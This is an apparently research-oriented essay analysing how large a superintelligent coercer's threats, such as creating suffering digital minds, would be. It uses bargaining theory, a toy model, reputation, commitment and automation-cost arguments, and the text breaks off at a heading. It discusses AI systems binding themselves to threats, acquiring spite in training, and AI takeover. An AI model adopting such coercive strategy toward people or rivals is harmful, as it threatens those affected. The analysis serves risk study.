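A superintelligent coercer wouldn't need chance to make its threat smaller, since it could create fewer suffering minds. Whether it should prefer a small threat or a small chance of carrying out a large one would depend on how the harm grows with the resources used. If the first units of resources do the most harm, the small threat does more expected harm with the same expected resources. If harm per unit rises with scale, perhaps because any execution requires extensive preparation, the small chance of a large threat does more.

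### Bargaining with variable threats

So far the demand has been fixed, and the threat has only had to be big enough to obtain it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) analyses a case where a stronger threat gets the coercer a better deal. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain. Nash assumed that both parties can bind themselves to their threats and know each other's payoffs.

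The solution is especially simple if payoffs are transferable, which means that one party can give up a unit of payoff and the other gains exactly one unit, as with money between Alice and Bob. Each party then gets its fallback plus half of what they save by agreeing. If *S* is the most they can have together, and *A* and *B* are what Alice and Bob would have without an agreement, Alice gets

*A* + (*S* − *A* − *B*)/2 = (*S* + *A* − *B*)/2

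Without the button, *A* and *B* are both $10,000 and Alice keeps her $10,000. With it, *A* is $9,500 and *B* is $0, so she gets ($20,000 + $9,500)/2 = $14,750 and Bob keeps $5,250. The threat earns her $4,750, nearly five times what she asked for in Baumann's example.

Alice's payoff in this formula depends on the difference between the two fallbacks. If carrying out a threat would harm Alice by *x* and Bob by *h*, adding it raises her payoff by (*h* − *x*)/2, so any threat that would hurt Bob more than it would hurt her is worth adding.

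Other theories give the same answer. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that the main solutions of this type, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, coincide for two parties with transferable payoffs and complete information. In these solutions, the parties split the joint maximum equally, and then the strategically weaker party pays the stronger one. Kalai and Kalai offer this mainly as guidance for an arbitrator and don't claim that it describes how people actually bargain. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), however, think it reasonable to expect parties to divide the total according to their power to threaten each other.

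Bob would have been better off if neither of them could make commitments. Alice would then not have pressed the button, because pressing it only costs her money, and Bob would have kept his $10,000. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes the general point that Nash's solution can leave a party worse off than a Nash equilibrium, in which neither party could do better by changing only its own choice.

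How much would Alice commit if she could choose the size of the threat? With constant returns, each dollar of cost does $20 of harm, and her gain is

(20*x* − *x*)/2 = 9.5*x*

Her gain grows with every dollar she commits, so she commits her entire $10,000. This assumes that Bob can pay whatever the bargain requires, even by going into debt. If he can hand over only the $10,000 he owns, she can get all of it by committing about $1,050, and committing more gains her nothing. The limit then depends on how much the target has to lose, so a coercer has much more reason to keep committing resources against a target that controls many galaxies.

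Diminishing returns would also stop her earlier. Suppose that spending *x* does 60√*x* of harm. Her gain is then (60√*x* − *x*)/2. This is largest at *x* = $900, where 30/√*x* = 1, because each dollar beyond that hurts Bob by less than a dollar. The threat would do $1,800 of harm and earn her $450.

Diminishing returns are therefore important to the sceptic's case, but they may not apply to suffering. A second suffering mind takes about as much power to run as the first, and a target that cares equally about every sufferer will find the billionth as bad as the first. Returns would diminish if the target sees no extra suffering in identical copies, or if it places a limit on how bad suffering can be in total. Even in the example, Alice commits 9% of her endowment. For that share to shrink to one trillionth, returns would have to fall off extremely early.

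All these figures are for what Alice commits. In Nash's theory the two always reach an agreement, so she could commit everything she owns and spend none of it. The commitments can become so large because she never has to weigh a stronger bargaining position against what she would lose by carrying out the threat.

### A toy model

A toy model can combine Schelling's risk of failure with the advantages of a bigger threat. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how real systems would behave.

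The coercer demands *d* and commits to spending *x* to do *tx* of harm if the target refuses, and it always follows through. A fraction ε of targets never yield, however big the threat. The rest, the ordinary targets, compare the demand with the harm they expect. Each of them refuses if its estimate of the chance that the coercer will follow through is below the critical risk, *d*/(*tx*). These estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an ordinary target refuses with probability *d*/(*tx*), as long as the harm is at least as large as the demand.

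Altogether, the probability of refusal is

*R* = ε + (1 − ε)*d*/(*tx*)

The coercer wins *d* if the target yields and loses *x* if it refuses, so its expected gain is

(1 − *R*)*d* − *Rx* = (1 − ε)*d* − (1 − ε)*d*/*t* − (1 − ε)*d*²/(*tx*) − ε*x*

The coercer's choice of *x* affects only the last two terms. The term (1 − ε)*d*²/(*tx*) is what it fails to win because ordinary targets refuse, and this shrinks as the threat grows. The term ε*x* is what it spends on the targets that never yield, and this grows with the threat. (Its average spending on ordinary targets stays the same, because a threat that costs twice as much fails against them half as often.) At the best size, a small increase in *x* would reduce the lost winnings by exactly as much as it added to the spending:

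(1 − ε)*d*²/(*tx*²) = ε

which gives

*x* = *d*√((1 − ε)/(ε*t*))

The table gives the results for a demand of $1,000 and a threat ratio of 20.

| Targets that never yield | Best amount to commit | Harm if executed | Probability of refusal | Average harm per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $224 | $4,500 | 61% | $2,700 |
| 5% | $975 | $19,500 | 9.9% | $1,900 |
| 0.5% | $3,150 | $63,000 | 2.1% | $1,300 |
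| 0.05% | $10,000 | $200,000 | 0.55% | $1,100 |

The coercer commits almost as much as it demands when 5% of targets never yield, and ten times as much, which is everything Alice owns, when only 0.05% never yield. Rarer refusals allow a larger threat because the coercer has to carry it out less often. If every target could eventually be made to yield, ε would be zero and the best threat would have no upper limit, much as in Nash's theory with constant returns.

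The last column shows why the size of an executed threat is a separate question from the average harm from threats. As refusals become rarer, the average harm falls even though each executed threat is far worse. A superintelligent coercer might be good at finding targets that will yield, which in this model would mean fewer but larger executed threats.

The best threat size is also proportional to the demand. If two rivals have equal endowments and the coercer demands half of the other's, it commits about 49% of its own when *t* = 20 and ε = 5%. Increasing the demand and the threat together raises the coercer's expected gain in proportion, so it has no reason to limit its demand. With ε = 5%, Alice would do best to demand all $10,000 of Bob's money and commit about $9,750 to the threat.

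A higher threat ratio lets the coercer commit less but increases the harm. If *t* quadruples, the best *x* halves and the harm *tx* doubles. Suppose again that the coercer demands half of a rival's equal endowment, and that 5% of targets never yield. The best share would be as small as one trillionth only if the threat ratio were about 5 × 10^24. The target would then find the executed threat nearly five trillion times as bad as losing everything it has.

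The model also implies a minimum size for threats. At a threat ratio of 20, threats stop being worthwhile once more than about 82% of targets never yield. Just before that point, the best threat costs about $105 and does about $2,100 of harm. Any threat worth making, at its best size, therefore does at least about twice as much harm as the demand. This is close to Baumann's rule of thumb that the compliance ratio should be below 1.

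### Which assumptions favour the sceptic

The reply that coercers size their threats to the stakes is right if "size" means how bad the harm is for the target. Even Schelling's smallest adequate threat has to be as bad for the target as meeting the demand. But this doesn't always imply that the threat would take a large share of the coercer's resources. The share can be tiny if the coercer demands only a trillionth of what it already has, or if it can do enormous harm with very few resources. Of these two cases, only the small demand would also keep the harm small.

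For large demands, the sceptic needs other assumptions, and the most useful would be that a large fraction of targets never yield or that failures do not depend on the size of the threat. In the toy model, raising ε from 0.05% to 50% makes the best threat about 45 times smaller. If failures are entirely independent of size, Schelling's minimum applies, and with a threat ratio of 20 the coercer commits only 5% of what it demands. A target might also become more stubborn as threats grow, for example because it sees a huge threat as proof that the coercer will come back for more. The toy model leaves this out by keeping ε the same for threats of every size.

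Risk aversion may help too. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that it might deter threats in high-stakes conflicts, where both sides can lose a great deal. Alice values every dollar equally, so she is willing to stake all $10,000 on a threat that Bob will probably not refuse. A more cautious Alice would commit less, since losing everything would hurt her more than ten times as much as losing a tenth of it. But Baumann points out in a footnote that the opposite could happen if making any threat at all has large drawbacks, such as preparation time or damage to the coercer's reputation. These make extortion less attractive, but a coercer that goes ahead anyway may increase both its demand and its threat to make the effort worthwhile.

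Oversized threats also gain the coercer little more than smaller ones, which supports the sceptic. With ε = 0.05%, the best threat costs $10,000 and has an expected gain of about $940, while a threat costing $1,000 has an expected gain of about $900. The coercer can therefore make its threat ten times smaller and keep 96% of the gain, so even a mild dislike of waste or a small risk of accidents could be reason enough to do so. These considerations are not enough to bring the threat below the scale of the demand, because reducing the cost from $1,000 to $100 would cut the expected gain to about $450, and at $50 nearly everyone would refuse.

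The toy model already favours the sceptic in one way, because it assumes that the coercer spends everything it committed after every refusal. If the coercer could sometimes stop partway or quietly fail to act without weakening the threat, each commitment would use fewer resources on average, and it would make larger ones. It could then spend much less than it had committed.

Other assumptions in the model work against the sceptic. It has constant returns and leaves out retaliation by the target, which would raise the cost of execution. It also assumes that targets find a threat costing $10,000 as believable as one costing $100. If, beyond some point, their estimates of the chance of execution instead fell in proportion as its cost rose, a larger threat would persuade no more of them, and the coercer would stop at that point.

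## Would a coercer carry out a large threat after a refusal?

We have assumed so far that Alice does what she announces, but the sceptic has good reason to question this. Suppose Bob refuses to pay her $1,000. Pressing the button would cost her $500 and wouldn't get her the $1,000, so she doesn't press it. Bob can work this out before he answers, so he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him. If she had to do some harm but could choose how much, she would do the minimum, because she can't recover what she spends on carrying out the threat. A target that reasons this way ignores large threats as well as small ones.

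Game theorists call this backward induction. One works out what a self-interested party would do at the last choice, then moves back to the choice before it. The method rules out another possible outcome, in which Bob pays because he expects Alice to press the button. In that outcome, Alice loses nothing by having a policy of pressing it, because she never has to follow it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, find the equivalent outcome in a similar game less plausible, because it depends on expecting someone to act irrationally when the time came.

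Alice might have no reason to press the button even if she had other people to threaten later. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain store that has a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war, which hurts both of them. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to frighten off, so it shares the market. Since nothing it does in the second-last town can change that, it has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town, even though fighting the first few competitors looks like a good way to frighten off the rest.

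Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the chain had fought every previous competitor, the next one would still expect it to share the market. Selten himself, in a 1974 working paper, called the gap between this result and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought that explaining how people act would require a theory of limited rationality. The sceptic can reply that a superintelligence would be much closer to the ideal reasoner than people are.

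### How much is a reputation worth?

The induction needs a last target. Milgrom and Roberts show that if there is always another market to come, the chain can rationally fight every competitor. The same calculation gives the most that a coercer should spend to protect its reputation. Let *g* be what it gains from each later encounter if targets believe its threats, and let δ be the weight it puts on the next encounter relative to the present one. (δ can reflect both impatience and the chance that there is no next encounter.) If executing a threat preserves all the later gains and backing down loses them all, the coercer should be willing to spend up to

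δ*g* + δ²*g* + δ³*g* + … = *g* × δ/(1 − δ)

For a gain of $1,000 and a δ of 0.9, this is $9,000. It falls to $1,000 if δ is 0.5 and rises to $99,000 if δ is 0.99. If there are no later targets, reputation gives the coercer no reason to spend anything.

The formula gives a ceiling and doesn't predict that the coercer will execute. The same model also has an equilibrium in which the chain never fights and every competitor enters. It has infinitely many others, and Milgrom and Roberts conclude that the theory has no effective predictive power in this case. The ceiling also assumes that every later target gives in. If 5% never do, and Alice has to spend just as much on each of them, her $9,000 ceiling falls to about $5,900.

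Even when the last target is known, a little doubt about the coercer's motives can restore the value of a reputation. Kreps and Wilson suppose that competitors see a slight chance that the chain enjoys fighting. A chain that doesn't enjoy it then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it doesn't.

Their result translates easily to threats. Suppose each target is in Bob's position, with a critical risk of 10%, and Alice gains $1,000 from each one that pays and spends $500 on each one she punishes. The last target gives in if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she enjoys doing harm. The threshold is 1% for the second-last target and one in a million for the sixth from last, because each encounter still to come multiplies the required chance by the critical risk.

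Milgrom and Roberts calculate how many competitors would challenge a chain that always fights. In the case of threats, suppose no target would refuse if it saw more than a 25% chance of execution. If targets initially see about one chance in a thousand that the coercer always executes, at most four will refuse, however many targets there are. If they see one chance in a billion, at most fourteen will. The coercer might always execute out of spite, because it is playing a larger game that the target can't see, or because it bound itself in advance. A rival would have to rule out all such possibilities with extreme confidence before it could rely on backward induction.

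Real price wars give some support to this account. Early twentieth-century government studies found many cases of shipping companies using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, though Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the companies' intentions are hard to establish.

### A few rivals dividing the universe

Carrying out a threat helps a coercer's reputation only if others see it. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, imagines a coercer with twenty targets. If one resists, the coercer can punish it to keep the other nineteen compliant, so it may even hope that one resists. The coercer harms even a target that has convincingly sworn never to give in, as a warning to the others. If each of the nineteen targets' compliance is worth $1,000, the coercer could justify spending up to $19,000 to punish the one that refused.

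Armstrong thinks the incentives reverse when many coercers face a single target, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. The target then has a reputation to protect, while no coercer has other targets to impress. For two parties with no comparable onlookers, such as the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, he finds no "best behaviour" and thinks the outcome depends heavily on individual decisions and personalities.

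A few superintelligences dividing the reachable universe would be closer to the Cold War case. If there are only two, and they divide everything once and for all, a refused coercer has no later gain to protect, so reputation gives it no reason to spend anything on carrying out its threat. Now suppose there are three with equal endowments, and one demands half of each rival's. If the first rival refuses, the coercer still hopes to win half an endowment from the second, so protecting its reputation could justify spending up to half its own endowment on carrying out the threat. If the second also refuses, reputation no longer justifies any spending, because no rivals remain to influence. With few rivals, there are fewer occasions when reputation justifies carrying out a threat, but each can justify spending an enormous amount.

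Two rivals may also meet more than once. Kreps and Wilson note that their analysis is the same whether the chain faces many competitors or one competitor with repeated chances to enter. A coercer that wants half of an equal rival's endowment could ask for it in ten equal instalments. If the rival refuses the first, the other nine are together worth 45% of an endowment, so the coercer should spend at most that much to protect them. The sceptic's argument therefore requires a small number of rivals and either a single division or rivals who are almost certain that the coercer would stop carrying out threats once doing so gained it less than it lost.

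### What if the coercer has bound itself?

If Alice makes a binding commitment, Bob can no longer rely on backward induction for protection, because she has no choice left to make after he refuses. She instead has to decide beforehand what to bind herself to.

Suppose she is 99% sure that he will pay the $1,000. She would then break even on the commitment at an execution cost of $99,000, since she would win $1,000 ninety-nine times for every time she lost $99,000. This is far more than she owns, so the only limit is her endowment. She might still prefer a smaller threat for the reasons that determined the best threat size in the toy model. But she doesn't need later targets to justify a large one, so a commitment can support very large spending even between two rivals who will meet only once.

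Advanced AI may make such commitments easier. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to carry out threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help groups trade even if they don't trust each other. Anyone who accepts this but denies that superintelligences could bind themselves to threats would have to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a shared legal system might enforce contracts and forbid threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious that such a system would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

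A coercer's decision theory might also prevent it from committing to a threat. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects from that moment on. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that agents who strictly follow this theory might be unable to commit to executing a threat, so targets could ignore them. This would apply to a coercer that can rely only on its own resolve. If it could set up an external mechanism to carry out the threat without a further decision, it would do so under causal decision theory whenever the expected gain was large enough.

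### Misjudging the other side

A commitment explains why Alice would press the button, but not why Bob would refuse if he knew she had to press it. He may refuse because he has misjudged her. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, similarly asks why states fight costly wars when both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. He argues that they may fail to agree because each has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it.

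Fearon imagines two states dividing $100, where a war would cost each $20. If both are certain they would win, neither will accept less than $80, and no division satisfies them both. Even if they agree about their relative strength, one may not know how much the other would endure to protect its interests. A state that demands more gains more if the other gives way, but runs a greater risk of war. Fearon shows that under very broad conditions a state's best demand carries some risk of war, if the state doesn't fear war too much.

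A state can't find out whether its rival would fight by asking, because a rival that would give way has every reason to say it would fight. A state can make its claim more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this may increase the risk of war. Alice and Bob have the same difficulty, because Alice wants Bob to think she will press the button and Bob wants Alice to think he will never pay.

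Alice's misjudgement of Bob can lead to a refusal, but by itself it gives her no reason to spend resources on carrying out her threat. A state that goes to war may win the territory it wanted, whereas Alice gains nothing by harming Bob once his refusal is final. Learning from his refusal that she was wrong about him does not weaken her reason to stop. To carry out a large threat, she would need a reputation to protect, a commitment to keep, or spite.

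Superintelligences might be better at avoiding such mistakes. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 sequence written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton suggests that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities, could make copies of themselves for rivals to inspect. The copies could report only what was needed to reach an agreement, which would protect a party with a secret weakness.

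But Clifton gives three reasons why this might not happen. Making a system more transparent could take time that it can't spare in a contest with its rivals. Early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. And even mature civilisations might be so complex that rivals could learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. The first two problems are most likely early on, when systems still control few resources, although a commitment made then could cover resources they acquire later. The third could persist even when rivals control a large part of the universe.

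*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two AI systems may understand each other much better than humans understand either, so the argument is only weak evidence about conflict between superintelligences.

### When harm is its own reward

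A spiteful coercer can gain from carrying out a threat even if she recovers none of the money she spends. At a threat ratio of 20, each dollar Alice spends costs Bob $20, so harming him is worthwhile to her if she values each dollar of his loss at more than five cents. If returns are constant, she should then spend her whole endowment.

The higher the threat ratio, the less spite a coercer needs to carry out its threat. If each unit of resources spent does a trillion units of harm to the target, the coercer gains from execution once it values a unit of harm at more than a trillionth of a unit of its own resources. This is a problem for a sceptic who relies on a high threat ratio to keep the share of resources spent on threats small.

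Weaker spite can still matter when combined with another motive. Suppose each dollar Alice spends costs Bob $20, and she values each dollar of his loss at four cents. She then gets 80 cents' worth of satisfaction per dollar spent, for a net cost of 20 cents, so a reputation worth $9,000 could justify spending $45,000. Diminishing returns would limit her spending. If spending *x* dollars does 60√*x* dollars of harm and spite is her only motive, she should spend $2.25 if she values each dollar of Bob's loss at five cents, and $225 if she values it at fifty cents.

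Clifton thinks pure spite, where an agent acts as though it only wants to minimise another's utility, is quite unlikely. He says the same of extreme unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it didn't want. Milder forms might develop during training. For example, if developers select AI systems for doing better than their rivals, a system can benefit from lowering a rival's score even if this also lowers its own somewhat.

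If Alice is spiteful enough, she would press the button even if she had never made a demand. Suppose she values Bob's losses at six cents to the dollar. The button costs $500 to press and gives her $600 worth of satisfaction, so Bob would be paying her to give up something she wants to do. Harm of this kind may be enormous, but it is only partly a result of the threat.

### When would a coercer stop early?

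Baumann suggests that a coercer might carry out part of a threat to show that it is committed. This can work even with a single target and no onlookers. A commenter on Armstrong's essay gives the example of a blackmailer who releases one compromising photograph to make the threat to release the rest more believable. Partial execution after the first refusal may therefore benefit the coercer, because the target can still change its mind.

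A coercer that remains free to choose should continue only while it expects to gain more from the next step than it spends. Suppose each further $100 that Alice spends on execution has a 20% chance of making Bob pay the $1,000 she demanded. The next step has an expected gain of $200, so she should take it. What she has already spent is irrelevant, even if ten failed steps have cost her $1,000. But Bob's continued refusal is evidence that he won't pay, and she should stop once the chance that the next step will work falls below 10%.

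If each side is unsure about the other's resolve, both may hold out. Kreps and Wilson analyse a version of the chain-store game in which the chain and a single competitor each have a reputation to protect. Each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even if both are almost certain at the outset to lose money in the short run.

A coercer that cares about its reputation could stop once onlookers have seen enough to take its threats seriously. The chain-store models can't be used to work out how much is enough, because the chain can only fight or share the market. A small demonstration might satisfy onlookers, which would support the sceptic's view. Or they might judge the coercer by whether it did everything it announced, in which case stopping after carrying out 1% of the threat could damage its reputation.

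Both sides gain by renegotiating during execution, because the coercer saves whatever it hasn't yet spent and the target avoids the rest of the harm. But the coercer may have reason to rule this out in advance. If Alice's threat is irrevocable, Bob's critical risk is 10%. If he can instead stop the execution by paying $1,000 after suffering $1,000 of harm, refusing costs him nothing if Alice is bluffing and $2,000 if she isn't. He should then refuse unless the chance of execution is above 50%. Because an escape clause makes it safer for Bob to test her, Alice may choose a commitment without one. If he then refuses by mistake, she has to carry out the whole threat even though they would both prefer to stop.

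Clifton suggests that agents could agree on fallback procedures in advance. If their first commitments were incompatible, they would try to settle the dispute through a second bargaining process, then a third if necessary. But a generous fallback would encourage refusals, for the same reason that Alice avoids an escape clause. A safe Pareto improvement is designed to avoid this problem. It is an arrangement that makes the outcome better for at least one party and worse for none, however the original conflict would have gone. The version Clifton cites requires a strong ability to make commitments and disclose information.

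Baumann notes that a coercer can't show commitment by partly executing a threat that can be carried out only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over. A threat to fill distant galaxies with suffering might be like this. If the coercer had no later targets to impress by then, it would have no reputational reason to carry out the threat, and the target would have little reason to fear the threat unless it believed that the coercer was spiteful or had made a commitment that would last that long.

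### Who gains from better prediction?

Baumann sees no obvious solution even if the coercer and the target can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the coercer would foresee this and never make the threat. But he finds it just as plausible that the coercer would verifiably commit to carrying out the threat, and that the target would foresee this and give in. By contrast, he notes that there is already a result for programs that can read each other's code in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each party gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

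If only one side can predict the other, the better predictor may be at a disadvantage. Baumann describes an argument that the worse predictor can make commitments that its opponent can verify, which is like moving first. An AI that could predict a human perfectly, but was opaque to the human, might therefore face a commitment that it had to accept. The argument applies equally to a coercer committed to carrying out its threat and to a target committed to refusing.

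The target's decision theory could also matter. Under some theories, an agent considers both what its choice causes and how that choice is linked to other agents' predictions of it. Such a target should refuse if refusing makes it sufficiently likely that a coercer would have predicted the refusal and stayed away, even when giving in would do it less harm at that point. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that would have been best before it learned anything about its situation, might even ignore evidence that a threat is credible. Baumann adds that the same kind of reasoning could restrain a coercer. If its decision to threaten others is correlated with their decisions to threaten it, it may do better to avoid extortion altogether.

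Perfect prediction would prevent most threats from being carried out, whichever side it favoured, because a coercer that foresaw a refusal would normally not make the threat. Armstrong's coercer is an exception, since it may punish a target that it knows will never give in to frighten other targets. Otherwise, threats would be carried out because of errors in prediction or commitments that one side made before it could predict the other. Better prediction would make executed threats rarer but, as in the toy model, not necessarily smaller.

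## Does automation make a large threat cheap to carry out?

A coercer that has bound itself to execute a threat still has to use resources to do so. For human coercers, this includes labour, because somebody has to give the orders and somebody else has to enforce them. A superintelligence could leave all of this to machines. If executing even an enormous threat then took almost no resources, the coercer's wish to save resources would no longer limit the harm.

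Whether it would do so depends on which costs automation removes. The table splits the cost of execution into four parts.

| Cost | What it covers | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding and supervising | Giving the order and checking that it takes effect | Nearly removes it |
| Preparing | Designing, building and protecting whatever the execution needs | Lowers it |
| Running | The energy and computing hardware in use while the execution lasts | Little, because physics sets the minimum |
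| Forgone uses | What the same energy and hardware would otherwise have done for the coercer | None, because it depends on the coercer's other goals |

The resources used to carry out a threat and the other uses forgone are overlapping parts of the same loss. A coercer that owns a star buys its light from nobody, so using the light deprives it only of whatever else it could have done with it. To find the total loss, one should therefore multiply the amount of energy and hardware the execution takes by what each unit would be worth in other uses, rather than add the two.

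Suppose that carrying out a threat without automation would cost Alice $100: $40 for supervision, $30 for preparation, and $30 for energy and hardware that she could have used for something else. If automation cuts supervision costs by 99% and preparation costs by 90%, the total falls to $33.40. Even with perfect automation, she would still have to spend the $30 on energy and hardware. This expense matters more when the threat takes a long time to carry out, because she prepares once but has to supply power throughout.

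More efficient computers reduce what Alice gives up to carry out a threat only if they help with execution more than with her own projects. If they double the number of minds that a watt can sustain, she needs half as many watts for the same threat. But if they also double what each watt can do for her own projects, she gives up as much of those projects as before.

In the toy model, automation also changes Alice's best threat if all her costs grow in proportion to the harm. Cutting those costs from $100 to $33.40 triples her threat ratio, which lowers her best outlay by about 42% and raises the harm by about 73%. If automation lowers only a fixed cost that she pays before Bob answers, such as design work, more threats become worth making but their best size doesn't change.

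### Would the coercer miss the resources?

A coercer may not regard even a trillionth of its endowment as negligible. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objected to the idea that an AI which cares slightly about humans would give them a slight share of its resources. The reader argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. The author replied that humans often do give up a little for things they care about slightly, but agreed that an AI which cares only about the final arrangement of matter might give up nothing.

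The same objection applies to a coercer deciding whether to carry out a threat. If it values every galaxy equally, giving up one galaxy out of a billion is as great a loss to it as giving up one out of two. Diminishing returns make less difference than one might expect. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, giving up 1% of them reduces its satisfaction by about 0.5%.

Executing a threat takes resources away from the coercer's other goals unless it has more than it can use. If it wants one galaxy and owns a billion, it could devote nearly all of them to executing a threat and lose nothing it cares about. This is an exception to step 1 of the sceptical argument, which otherwise seemed hard to dispute. Such a coercer would have no reason to demand resources, but it might demand that the target change its laws or give up a practice the coercer dislikes.

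However, a coercer with a billion spare galaxies could also offer some of them in trade without losing anything it needs. Wiblin, in an 80,000 Hours talk on war between galaxies, points out that a civilisation which wants another to stop doing something might achieve this with far fewer resources by negotiating or trading. The coercer would have a reason to threaten suffering only if the target refused to trade, or if it expected the threat to work better.

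### What nuclear arsenals cost

Nuclear weapons are probably the best historical example of a threat that takes few people to carry out and does damage far beyond its cost. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case, a doomsday machine that would automatically destroy all human life if the Soviet Union attacked the United States. He supposed for the sake of argument that it would cost $10 billion, just under 2% of US economic output that year. Kahn considered its low cost desirable in a deterrent, but he rejected the machine because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

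The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system known as Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. The system reduced the labour of deciding to almost nothing, but not the cost of the missiles, which the country had spent decades building.

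*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put the cost of the US nuclear weapons programme from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars, including future clean-up. Only about 7% of that was for the warheads. Most of the money went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines that would deliver them, on command systems and on defences.

The United States built about 70,000 warheads, so each cost roughly $6 million by itself and $83 million including its share of all other costs. If one destroyed a city worth $100 billion, the threat ratio would be about 17,000 using the lower cost and 1,200 using the higher one. An estimate that counts only the device that does the harm may therefore leave out most of a threat's cost.

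A country also pays for its arsenal before its leader has to decide whether to launch, and launching costs little more. A superintelligent coercer in this position would be a problem for the sceptic, because step 3 assumes that backing down saves resources. If the coercer has already spent nearly everything the threat requires and can't use the machinery for anything else, even a little spite or a slight concern for its reputation could be enough to make it carry out the threat.

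A threat to create suffering would probably differ from a nuclear threat because the coercer would use most of the resources after the refusal, and could still save them by backing down. A city destroyed by a warhead stays destroyed without any more energy, but digital minds suffer only while the coercer supplies power. And while a missile is of little use for anything but war, the computers that run these minds could run almost anything else.

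The analogy is also misleading in a way that favours the sceptic. A nuclear attack can destroy only what already exists, which limits the damage, but a coercer that creates its victims can keep causing harm for as long as it has power.

### One trillionth that doubles forty times

Preparing a large threat could take very few resources if machinery built more of itself. If the coercer invested one trillionth of its endowment in such machinery, 40 doublings would make it about as large as the whole endowment, since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion. It seems the coercer could then carry out a threat as large as everything it owns.

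Starting a large automated threat could take a very small share of a star's energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach, in order to assess whether aliens could have reached us from other galaxies. It assumes that the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams, but treats 500 tons as a reasonable upper limit. With the 30-gram design, launching about 1.5 billion probes takes six hours of the Sun's output in the version that needs the most energy. That is about one seven-trillionth of the energy the Sun will produce over its remaining life of roughly five billion years. With the 500-ton design, the launch takes 11,400 years of output, or about two millionths of the remaining energy.

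The growth could be fast. In the same paper, a project that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury surrounds the Sun with collectors in 31 years. That is about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average. But Armstrong and Sandberg assume that any task that can be performed can also be automated, so their result isn't evidence that full automation is possible.

They also measure energy, not what the coercer gives up. A simpler model by the astronomer David Kipping, who finds the earlier work too complicated, leaves that out too. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) explains that the model's key parameters are how often galaxies start producing probes, how fast the probes travel and when the first ones appear. What the coercer gives up for growth depends on whose resources the machinery absorbs as it doubles.

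Suppose first that the coercer would otherwise have had the resources the machinery absorbs. If the machinery grows from one trillionth of the coercer's endowment to half of it, the coercer loses half its endowment, whatever size the machinery started at. Starting small saves the coercer work at the beginning, but a coercer that plans ahead will count everything the machinery will absorb.

Diverting machinery to carry out a threat may, by itself, set the coercer back even less than the amount diverted suggests. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that delaying an AI's industrial expansion by about a month would probably reduce the resources it eventually reaches by well under a billionth. Diverting some machinery early on would similarly delay the coercer's growth a little, after which it could catch up. A very impatient coercer would mind the delay more. The lasting loss comes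 from the stars and galaxies that carrying out the threat occupies.

If nobody owns the resources yet, the coercer gives up the value it could have gotten from using or trading them, which could be a great deal. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* puts the gain from taking the solar system's unclaimed resources at about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country or company that took them could outgrow all its rivals without any military action. A coercer that let its execution machinery absorb them would give up that advantage.

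If a 30-gram replicator is enough to claim a distant galaxy for carrying out a threat, another is enough to claim it for the coercer's own goals. The easier expansion is, the fewer galaxies there are that the coercer could reach but wouldn't have taken anyway. Growth therefore makes it easy to start carrying out a large threat, but the coercer still gives up resources it could have used for its own goals, unless it has no other use for what it absorbs.

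The remaining possibility is that the machinery absorbs the target's resources. This would hurt the target twice, but the coercer would first have to capture those resources. Millidge (2025), an AI researcher whose essay is the basis of Wiblin's talk, considers a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have reached the limits of technology. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than a well-prepared defender, and probably more than it could gain by taking over the other galaxy. He says he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points. Even if conquest is easy, the coercer could keep the resources it captures, so using them to carry out the threat still means giving them up.

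### How long could an execution last?

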